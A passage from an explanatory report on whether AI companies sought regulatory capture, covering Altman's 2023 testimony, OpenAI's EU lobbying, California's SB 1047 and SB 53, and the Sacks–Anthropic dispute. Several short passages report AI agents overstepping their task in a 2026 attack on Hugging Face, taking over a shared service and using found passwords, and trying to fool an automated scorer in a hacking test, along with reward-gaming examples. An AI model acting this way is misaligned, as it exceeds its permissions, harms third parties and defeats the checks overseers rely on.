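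Others at the hearing were already thinking about regulatory capture. Gary Marcus, another witness, supported an agency but warned of rules so burdensome that "only the big players" could comply. He added that Altman, sitting next to him, seemed sincere in his fears. Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, thought that an agency without enough scientists would be no match for the companies. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and wanted rules for risky uses of AI rather than for the technology itself.

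### Why the proposal aroused suspicion

OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier and led the market. It could afford lawyers and safety staff, and Microsoft had invested $13 billion in it. Altman told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI, but a chief executive has other reasons to want his company to stay ahead.

Senator Cory Booker asked Altman whether it was dangerous for a few companies to control AI. Altman saw dangers but also benefits, because the government would have fewer developers to watch. He added that only a small number of companies could afford to train frontier models anyway. His answer was particularly convenient for OpenAI. The point about oversight is a real safety argument, but a company hoping to keep out competitors could make it too.

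Twelve days before the hearing, Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, published a leaked Google memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", an investor's term for a lasting advantage over competitors. Fortune (2023) named the author as Luke Sernau, a senior Google engineer, who had circulated the memo inside the company in early April.

Sernau's main evidence was what happened after someone leaked LLaMA, a Meta model, in March. Within weeks, volunteers had adapted it to hold conversations and run on a laptop. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves most of a model unchanged and trains a relatively small set of extra numbers. Sernau put the typical cost of adapting a model at about $100. In one test, users preferred an adapted model called Koala to ChatGPT, or had no preference, more than half the time. He asked who would pay for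 a restricted Google product if a free, unrestricted one was about as good.

The memo shows that the leading companies could have had a motive to restrict open models, but it is weak evidence that they acted on it. It was one employee's opinion, and Patel and Ahmad disagreed with it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that summer that he thought the memo was genuine but rejected its conclusions. Sernau wanted Google to publish some models of its own and cooperate with the people improving Meta's, and he did not suggest using regulation against open models.

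The $100 also paid only for adapting LLaMA, not for training it, which cost far more. A threshold based on the computation needed to train a model from scratch would have exempted the volunteers, but it could have covered Meta if it trained a large enough model. Altman's promise to protect open-source work would have helped open-source developers most while their models were well behind. If the models caught up, as Sernau expected, their publishers would need licenses just as the models began to threaten OpenAI's sales. Regulators might refuse some of them, since people can remove an open model's safeguards.

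Such a rule could protect both the public from dangerous open models and OpenAI's profits, so Altman's testimony can't show which mattered more to him. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, a critical study of six Senate hearings, treats his concern for small companies as rhetoric. She points out that large technology companies often buy AI start-ups or hire away their founders. That is a good reason to distrust the industry's stated concern for small business, but Altman was also describing an exemption that Congress could have written into a bill.

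### The accusers and their interests

In June 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen applied the story of the bootleggers and the Baptists to AI in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He cast some AI executives as bootleggers who would make more money if the government protected a cartel of approved companies from start-ups and open-source competition. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI start-ups, and he sat on Meta's board. The firm had also reportedly bought shares in OpenAI that spring, so he stood to gain something if OpenAI prospered, but light regulation suited most of his interests.

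Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made the charge in an interview with the Australian Financial Review in October. He said some large companies would rather not compete with open source, "so they’re creating fear of AI leading to human extinction" (SiliconANGLE, 2023). He called licensing a "colossally dumb idea" but said he supported thoughtful regulation. Business Insider noted that Ng had taught Altman at Stanford. Ng also ran a fund that builds AI start-ups, which benefit from cheap models and few barriers.

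Around the time of Ng's interview, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on X that Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were lobbying on a massive scale and trying to capture the regulation of AI. He feared that if they succeeded, a few companies would control the technology. Meta had its own reason to oppose limits on open models. It had released Llama 2 for commercial use in July, and Sernau had called Meta the one clear winner from the LLaMA leak, because outsiders were improving its technology for free.

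All three accusers argued mainly from what the leading companies stood to gain, and none pointed to a clause that OpenAI had drafted to shut out a competitor. Ng's version is the hardest to defend, because the fear of AI catastrophe is older than the companies. It is more plausible that the companies used that fear to ask for rules that would suit them.

Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, which doesn't fit the idea of a big-tech conspiracy. This is a good answer to the claim that companies invented the fear. But Hinton could sincerely support regulation while the companies supported it for their own gain, so his reply does little to clear OpenAI.

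Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and denied that Google DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. He argued that governments should start discussing superintelligence well before it arrived. His denial is weak evidence by itself because he ran one of the accused companies, and the requests those companies made in private are better evidence.

### What OpenAI asked for in Brussels

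Some of that evidence was already public. In June 2023, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described documents that TIME had obtained from the European Commission through freedom of information requests. The EU was then writing its AI Act, which placed strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. In June 2022, three OpenAI employees had told Commission officials they worried that the law would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk. That September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper.

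The requests below come from OpenAI's white paper and from Perrigo's account of it.

| Proposed rule | What OpenAI wanted | OpenAI's argument |
|---|---|---|
| A developer of a general-purpose system could avoid high-risk duties by forbidding high-risk uses, but not if it had reason to expect misuse | An exemption for developers that forbid such uses, regularly check for misuse and take reasonable steps against it | The proposed rule would reward developers for not looking for misuse |
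| Systems producing text that could pass for a person's would be high-risk | No such rule, with labeling requirements instead | The rule could cover GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E by accident |
| A developer would have to reassess a high-risk system after substantial changes | An exemption for changes that improve safety | Reassessment could delay urgent fixes |
| Many uses in education and employment would be high-risk | Exemptions for uses such as drafting job descriptions or exam questions | A person would review the result |

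The version of the law that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the rule on text that could pass for a person's. It also put powerful general-purpose models in a separate category with fewer duties than high-risk systems. OpenAI told Perrigo it had supported the separate category. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for an overview of its approach to safety, and that it supported the EU's goal of making AI safe.

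It is harder to show that OpenAI caused these changes, because Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar ones. In the same month as the white paper, industry associations asked the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the law altogether, according to BSA's *A Balanced Approach to General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2022). Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022) quotes a US government warning that some of the proposed duties would be impossible for developers to meet. OpenAI asked for less than the associations did, since it accepted regular checks for misuse as a condition of its exemption.

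OpenAI did not escape regulation either. ChatGPT's popularity took EU legislators by surprise (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets specific duties for general-purpose models and creates a narrower category for the most capable of them (Smith, Stanley and colleagues, 2024, *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*).

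The contrast between Altman's testimony and the white paper is also less stark than it appears. OpenAI sent the white paper eight months before the hearing, and it concerned GPT-3 and DALL·E, which were much weaker than the models Altman wanted to license. A person can consistently want light rules for an image generator and strict ones for a system approaching AGI. But this position placed very little burden on OpenAI, because the strict rules would apply to products it did not yet sell. Later in May 2023, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he soon withdrew the warning.

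OpenAI's requests in Brussels fit the kind of capture in which a company weakens the rules that apply to it, rather than the kind in which it burdens its rivals. But weaker rules for developers can also shift costs onto smaller firms. Google and Microsoft, for example, wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that apply AI to high-risk uses, which are often smaller than the companies that build the models.

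Wei and colleagues count weaker rules as capture only if they harm the public, and an exemption for urgent safety fixes might well help the public. The exemption for general-purpose models is harder to defend, since its value would depend on how well each company policed its own customers. Altman's testimony could have led to rules that kept out competitors only if Congress had set a low threshold for requiring a license or made the license expensive.

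### The executive order

In September 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced AI models, despite Hawley's earlier doubts about agencies. Congress did not pass their plan and never created a license for AI developers.

On October 30, the day Ng's interview appeared, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, how they protected its parameters, and how it had performed in safety tests. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, low enough to cover some smaller biological tools.

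The order contained much less than Altman had proposed. It did not create a licensing agency, require independent audits of the companies' models, or give officials new power to block a model's release, even if they learned that the model was dangerous. It directed the Commerce Department to study open-weight models, and in July 2024 the department recommended monitoring them but not restricting them for the time being.

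The order would have been a poor way to shut out competitors. A company that could pay for more than 10^26 operations could afford to write reports, and start-ups adapting existing models would generally have had nothing to report. Opponents could still worry that the government would later lower the threshold or turn reporting into licensing.

The reporting requirement ended on January 20, 2025, when Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on the day he returned to office. Biden had based the requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, so neither president needed a vote in Congress to create or cancel it. The Commerce Department had proposed making the reports quarterly in September 2024, but it had not completed that rule when the order was revoked.

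## California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024

Biden's order only asked large developers for reports, but a California bill would have let the state sue them when their models caused disasters. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Assembly passed it 48–16 and the Senate 30–9 at the end of August, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. While the bill was pending, companies that had praised regulation in general had to take a position on it.

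### Safety plans, audits and penalties

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to "covered models", defined through 2026 as models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud computing prices. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model, or trained it further on new data, took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

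The bill would have required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft, make sure it could be shut down, and write a safety plan. The developer could choose its own tests, but the plan had to explain how they would reveal whether the model, or altered copies of it, might cause a disaster. The developer had to publish the plan but could remove trade secrets and details that endangered the public. Unlike Altman's 2023 proposal, the bill did not require a license, but it prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm".

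Developers would also have had to tell the state attorney general about safety incidents within 72 hours. From 2026, they would have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish an edited version of the auditor's report.

The attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for repeat violations. For the cheapest covered model, the maximums were about $10 million and $30 million. These penalties applied only when a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or had created an imminent threat to public safety. But a court could order a developer to comply before any harm occurred, and could award damages afterwards.

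The bill also barred developers from silencing or punishing employees who warned the state about a dangerous model, even if the model was too small for the bill's other rules to apply. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, supported the bill partly for this reason. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), he believed such a law would have prevented or exposed a 2022 incident in which, he says, Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without approval. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to raise concerns.

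### What counted as critical harm

| Critical harm in the bill | Minimum damage | Related scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Someone makes or uses a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Mass casualties | A pandemic made with AI help |
| A model attacks critical infrastructure, or gives precise instructions for an attack | Mass casualties or $500 million | A large cyberattack |
| A model with little human oversight does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it | Mass casualties or $500 million | Agents acting without orders, or a takeover |
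| Another grave harm to public safety | Comparable to the others | Possibly a coup |

The bill covered misuse and misalignment but not a gradual loss of human influence, which might not be caused by any single model. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, so the test was uplift, meaning whether the model added to what people could already do. Its financial threshold was low for a catastrophe, at one-twentieth of the White House's estimate of the damage from the NotPetya cyberattack.

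The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 did far too little damage to count as critical harm. But the bill defined safety incidents to include a model acting in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Five days before its agents found valid Hugging Face passwords, OpenAI knew that they had taken over a shared software service. If the bill had covered its models and the takeover had met that standard, OpenAI would have had to report it before the attack began.

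### Who the bill would have covered

The bill probably covered no existing model when the legislature debated it. A State Assembly committee analysis described its targets as models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist." Training GPT-4 had probably taken far fewer operations than the bill's threshold of 10^26. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open-weight models of 2024, had taken about 3.8 × 10^25, according to Meta.

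That would soon have changed. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) cited an estimate that the computation used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold each year. At that rate, a successor to Llama 3.1 would pass 10^26 operations in about eight months. The companies most likely to be covered were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

A start-up that adapted Llama would have had no duties as a developer. One that fine-tuned a future covered model would have had them only if it used nearly as much computation as Meta used to train Llama 3.1. A start-up that spent more than $100 million training its own model would have had the same duties as Google, because the bill had no exemption based on revenue. If meeting them cost $2 million a year, as in the earlier worked example, that would be at most 2% of what it spent on training. That burden would be unlikely to decide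 whether such a company survives.

The bill did not exempt universities, but hardly any could spend $100 million on one model. It also proposed CalCompute, a public computing center that could have helped researchers and small companies. The CalCompute provisions would have taken effect only if the legislature later funded them, and at first they required only a plan.

### The positions companies took

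Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator criticized versions of the bill that the legislature later softened. OpenAI wrote about the bill on August 21, after the main amendments, and Anthropic wrote both before and after them.

| Who | Position | Main argument | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Washington should regulate frontier models, and state rules could drive away talent | Duties for its next models |
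| Anthropic, July | Would support it only with amendments | Too much enforcement before any harm, and a new agency with vague powers | The same, though it already had a safety plan |
| Anthropic, August | Thought the benefits "likely outweigh its costs" | The amendments had fixed many problems | Unchanged |
| Google | Critical | California would become one of the world's least favorable places to develop AI | Duties for its next models |
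| Meta | Critical | No accepted standards existed, and the duties on open models were unrealistic | Publishes the weights of its largest models |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed | It would hurt start-ups and open-source developers | Investments in nearly 100 AI firms |
| Y Combinator, with more than 130 founders | Opposed | Vague wording could "kill California tech" | Funds start-ups |
| Elon Musk | Supported, with some reluctance | Governments should regulate AI like other risky products | Owned xAI, a newer frontier developer |
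| More than 100 current and former employees of AI companies | Supported | The most powerful models might soon pose severe risks | Protection for whistleblowers |

The Google, Meta and Y Combinator entries rest mainly on quotations in The Markup. It is uncertain whether Google made the complaint about an unfavorable state, because a Reuters report in ThePrint attributes it to Meta. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Meta's objections to missing standards and unrealistic duties. Musk posted his view on X, and the employees signed a public letter to Newsom in September.

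### How well the capture theory fits

The response to SB 1047 is poor evidence that the industry as a whole was using fear of AI to obtain burdensome rules. If leading developers wanted costly rules to keep out competitors, they should have supported the bill, especially in its stricter early form, but three of the five companies most likely to be covered opposed or criticized it. Of the other two, Anthropic refused to support the early version, and Musk's company was trying to catch up with the leaders.

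Anthropic best fits a narrower version of the regulatory capture theory. In July, Anthropic (2024) wrote that its own safety policy was a reasonable burden for any company able to train a covered model. A law requiring similar policies would cost it little and force slower competitors to catch up. The bill also would have required courts to consider how a developer's safety plan compared with those of similar developers, which could have favored companies with large safety teams.

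But Anthropic mostly asked for weaker rules. It wanted the state to stop prescribing the contents of safety plans and instead hold companies liable if a bad plan contributed to an actual catastrophe. It also proposed abolishing the planned Frontier Model Division, narrowing whistleblower protections, and giving companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report incidents. Legislators abolished the division but gave some of its powers to another agency, and they kept the 72-hour deadline. They also removed a rule requiring uniform prices for computing and AI models, as Anthropic had asked. Small customers might have benefited from that rule, so removing it is easier to describe as a favor to large companies than abolishing the division is.

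By August, Anthropic (2024) considered the burden manageable for "companies like ours" and expected the law to largely exempt smaller ones. A company trying to eliminate small competitors would not want that exemption, but the exemption would not stop Anthropic from gaining an advantage over large ones. Anthropic's support was also hesitant, and when it endorsed a later California bill, it criticized SB 1047 for its "prescriptive technical mandates."

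OpenAI's behavior fits the other kind of capture better, in which companies try to avoid rules. Altman had asked the Senate for licensing and independent audits in 2023, but OpenAI (2024) opposed a bill with audits and no license. OpenAI said it preferred federal law because federal agencies know more about weapons and national security. That was a serious reason, and the preference was not new, since Altman had proposed a federal agency. But Congress had not passed such a law, and the federal bills OpenAI said it supported would mainly have backed a safety institute, research access and education. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized a single provision. That was slightly unfair, because OpenAI had objected to giving state officials responsibility for weapons risks.

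Trade associations went further than the companies did. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), industry groups called the harms the bill addressed "entirely theoretical". Google was a member of NetChoice, but executives at Google DeepMind had signed the 2023 statement on extinction. The groups were right that nobody had used a model covered by the bill to cause mass casualties, but a law meant to prevent the first such disaster has to be passed before it happens.

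### Liability for altered open models

Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would handicap entrepreneurs and open-source projects "to the benefit of big tech." Its investments gave it a reason to say so, but Mozilla's *Statement on SB 1047* (2024) also warned that the bill could further concentrate AI in a few large technology companies. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, has competed with such companies for decades.

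The critics' best argument is that the bill could have discouraged developers from publishing their models. The bill required reasonable care to prevent disasters caused by altered copies of a model as well as the original. Since anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, Meta might have had to show that a model would be safe without them, or risk a lawsuit over what a stranger did with it. Nobody knew how a court would apply "reasonable care" here. If Meta responded by keeping its models private, start-ups that depended on them would lose a free source of models. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explains that many start-ups use open models because they can't afford to train their own.

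Senator Scott Wiener and his allies replied to the bill's critics. At a meeting at Y Combinator, Wiener said that he supported open source. His office stressed that the bill put duties only on a handful of very large developers and none on start-ups or business customers. The shutdown requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled, so Meta would not have had to switch off a model on someone else's computer. The bill also required reasonable care rather than a guarantee, and a company that fine-tuned a model heavily enough would become responsible for the result.

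These replies answer the complaint about shutdowns but only part of the complaint about liability. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes liability for models that developers "directly control", but the bill's ban on unreasonably dangerous releases had no such limit. The definition of altered copies was also confusing, because its literal wording excluded copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million, although safety plans had to consider every kind of alteration.

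Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, thought companies were mainly afraid of being held responsible for their products, as most other manufacturers are. That explains some of the opposition from large companies but not Mozilla's. The dispute is hard to settle because anyone can remove an open model's safeguards, which makes the model expensive to defend in court and can also make it dangerous. Legal uncertainty that discouraged the publication of such a model would benefit OpenAI whether or not the model was dangerous, but it would serve the law's purpose only if the model was dangerous, for example if removing its safeguards would let a novice make a biological weapon.

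Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if the bill passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese ones, would overtake American ones within a year. Chinese developers had published many of the leading open-weight models by 2026 without the bill becoming law, although the law might have made this happen sooner.

### Could the thresholds reach start-ups?

Critics also feared that a bill aimed at the largest developers would gradually cover all of them. From 2027, the bill would have let a state agency change the number of training operations above which a model was covered each year. Andreessen Horowitz compared this with 1990s export controls on "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone. The firm also counted at least three existing models trained with more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but that threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already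 covered.

The comparison with phones leaves out the $100 million condition, which the agency could not lower. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million one year and half as much a few years later, the law would no longer cover a new model trained with that amount. Even if the agency had lowered the limit to 10^24 operations, the law would not have covered a model that cost $20 million. A future legislature could have lowered the dollar figure, but it could also have passed a law for small companies even if SB 1047 had never existed.

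The law would have applied only to companies that spent $100 million on computing for a single model. This condition would have protected fewer start-ups as they raised more money. Andreessen Horowitz noted that several companies it funded had received well over $100 million to train models, but raising that much would not by itself have brought them under the law.

### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered "only the most expensive and large-scale models". He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The investors made almost the opposite complaint, that the bill would burden small developers. Newsom had a point about specialized biological tools, for which Biden's order had a much lower threshold and SB 1047 had none. A separate rule could have covered these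 tools without covering every small company.

Newsom also complained that the bill ignored how people would use a model, so that strict standards would apply even to basic functions of a large system. But the same model can draft emails for one customer and answer another's questions about viruses, and rules based only on intended use would do little about a customer who lies about their intentions.

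Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might need its own law if Congress did nothing. But he wanted rules based on better evidence about what AI systems can do. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. Senator Scott Wiener said in a statement from his office that the veto left the companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

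The campaign group Accountable Tech called the veto "a massive giveaway to Big Tech companies", according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). OpenAI and the industry associations got the outcome they had asked for. Newsom also had a reason to keep AI companies happy, since by his count 32 of the world's 50 leading ones were in California. But start-up investors, Mozilla and several Democratic members of Congress had also opposed the bill, and his main objection implied that a law should cover more models, which the large companies had not requested. In the month of the veto, he asked academics and industry experts to recommend a different approach, and Wiener used their work in a new bill the following year.

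## State transparency laws and the charge against Anthropic, 2025 to 2026

Wiener's new bill, SB 53, mainly required the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and New York and Illinois later adopted similar laws. Two weeks after the California signing, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. Much of that accusation can be checked against the laws themselves.

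### Three laws on one model

In the table, a "large developer" is a company that has used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Full duties fall on | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
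| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarize risk tests; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a framework; summarize risk tests; register with the state | All of these, plus a yearly outside audit |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
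| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Anthropic | Supported it | Supported the final version | Supported it |
| OpenAI | Could "live with it" after it passed | Supported the final version | Supported it, after first backing a different bill |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers sell the same models across the country.

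The laws define catastrophic risk as the risk of one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or escaping control. This definition covers most of the misuse and misalignment scenarios but not a gradual loss of human influence. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover a president lawfully ordering military AI to obey him alone.

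A safety framework is a company's own plan for testing its models and responding to danger. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law's text, shows that the state can fine a large developer for breaking its framework. A company that promises little in its framework can therefore easily comply. The developer may also rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law would make a company explain a change like Anthropic's rewording of its CB-2 threshold, but would not prevent it.

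Legislators weakened two of the laws before they were final. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists late changes to SB 53, including lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million and counting some safety incidents only if they caused actual harm. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* explains that the resulting amendments cut the penalties from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York also dropped a requirement for outside audits after months of negotiations with "heavy industry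 influence."

A first penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity may deter companies more than the fine does.

Under the narrower definition of an incident in SB 53, California's main AI safety law, the best-documented AI attack of 2026 may not have been reportable. The law was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, but the attack injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion in damage. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behavior. It is debatable whether this provision covers the agents' attempts to fool an automated scorer during a hacking test.

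### What the $500 million threshold does

These laws would not apply to the smaller firm in the earlier example, which lost its entire profit to compliance costs, unless it trained a frontier model. Even then, it would avoid most of the cost. California's definition counts the computation a developer uses itself, so a start-up that adapts someone else's frontier model does not take on the original developer's duties.

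In California, a smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about it, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. The company must also report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risks, and let employees responsible for managing such risks report dangers without punishment. But the section of SB 53 that sets fines for breaking the transparency rules names only large developers.

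The claim that SB 53 crushes start-ups is therefore very weak. New York's original bill was more open to this criticism because it defined large developers by how much computing they used, which could include start-ups without revenue. The amendments replaced that test with California's revenue threshold.

Some costs could still fall unevenly among the companies above the threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes large developers pay for the office that supervises them, in "pro rata shares". If that means equal shares, a company with $600 million in revenue would pay as much as Google. A growing company might also have to meet slightly different rules in several states. These are real complaints, but they concern companies with at least half a billion dollars in revenue.

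Open-weight developers have less to fear from the three laws than they did from SB 1047. The best argument against that bill was that it would have required developers to take reasonable care that altered copies of their models caused no disaster. The three laws do not require this. Meta would have to publish its risk assessments when it released a large model, but it could still release the model.

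The threshold may exempt too many companies. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without selling a product. If a company like that trained a frontier model, it would have only the lighter duties, however dangerous the model was. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need another law.

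### Jack Clark's essay and the replies

The dispute of October 2025 began with a speech by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy. In the speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) compares humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes, but Clark says people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine."

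In support, he says that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed more signs of recognizing its own situation than earlier models had, and that AI was starting to write parts of the tools used to build its successors. He also recalls the boat that drove in circles to collect points, which he and Amodei wrote about at OpenAI in 2016, and argues that a chatbot trained to seem helpful has much the same problem.

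Clark's proposals are much milder than his imagery. He wants companies to listen to the public, and he wants the public to force companies to share information about jobs, mental health and misaligned systems. He does not ask for licenses or for limits on who may build AI. But his language made him easy to criticize. He describes the pile of clothes beginning to move and says he is sure "it is coming to life," though he also says his argument does not depend on whether AI is self-aware.

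Sacks replied on X the day after Clark published the essay. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as saying Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many subjects and had backed SB 53 only because Congress was moving slowly. He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine. He also argued that simple rules, with thresholds to protect start-ups, could prevent a harsher reaction later, like the one he thinks held back nuclear power.

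A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He points out that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the start-up exemption, and adds that harming start-ups would make no sense because Anthropic sells to tens of thousands of them. That is a good answer about start-ups as customers, but a company can want many start-ups to buy its models and few to build competing ones. He also says SB 53 applies only to the very largest companies, which is slightly too strong because smaller frontier developers also have duties under it, though lighter ones.

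404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* notes that many critics of the industry share part of Sacks's suspicion, because frightening talk about AI makes the companies seem more powerful and valuable. It finds the argument less compelling from Sacks, a venture capitalist who could influence policy from inside the White House. By then, Sacks had also accused Anthropic of trying to bring in "Woke AI" through Democratic states, a separate complaint from regulatory capture.

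### Which parts of the charge hold up

Anthropic helped pass one important state AI law, SB 53, but it was far from principally responsible for all the states' AI bills. It was the only major AI company to support SB 53 publicly, and it helped shape the threshold. Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025 as the successor to SB 1047, which Anthropic had at first refused to support. When New York's legislature passed the original RAISE Act that June, Clark criticized it as too broad and warned that it could hurt smaller companies. State legislators introduced more than a thousand AI bills in 2025, many of them about fake videos, hiring software or chatbots.

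If the laws barely affect start-ups, any gain to Anthropic would have to come from burdening its large competitors. According to SB 53, the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, so OpenAI and Google would have little new work. A large company that had neglected such work would have to catch up, which might help Anthropic a little. But the public would also learn something about the risks from that company's models, and it is hard to think of a less burdensome rule that would achieve this.

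The word "fear-mongering" implies that the danger is invented or exaggerated. Events after October 2025 can help show whether it is, though SB 53 cannot settle the question. Clark's worry that models would pursue badly chosen rewards in strange ways looks more reasonable after the attack on Hugging Face, but his suggestion that AI is coming to life does not.

Anthropic may have supported SB 53 partly for selfish reasons, since nobody outside the company can observe its motives. But to show that SB 53 was a bad law, Sacks needed to show that it harmed someone it should not have, whatever Anthropic's motives were. There is little in the text of the law to support that claim.

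Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argued that more regulation would entrench Anthropic. By then Amodei wanted mandatory outside testing. The charge deserves more weight against that proposal than against a requirement to publish a plan, because only testing can delay a competitor's product.

### Research timed to product launches

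Sacks later also claimed that Anthropic times alarming research to coincide with product launches. The two often do coincide, partly because developers test a new model before releasing it and publish the results with it. Since January 2026, SB 53 has also required large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments before or when they release a new frontier model. An alarming result about a new model will therefore usually appear on launch day, regardless of marketing plans.

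Research that is not about the new model is a better test, but some of it will inevitably be published near a launch by chance. Suppose a company releases a model every eight weeks, and a critic counts any study published within two weeks before or after a release. Four of every eight weeks would count, so about half of all studies would seem suspiciously timed even if the company chose the dates at random. To support his claim, Sacks would need to show that Anthropic's alarming studies cluster around launches more than its other studies do.

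Even if he showed this, the studies could still be correct. Timing matters more if the company also withholds reassuring results or delays alarming ones until they are useful. Outsiders would need access to unpublished work to know whether it does.

### Leading the Future and Public First Action

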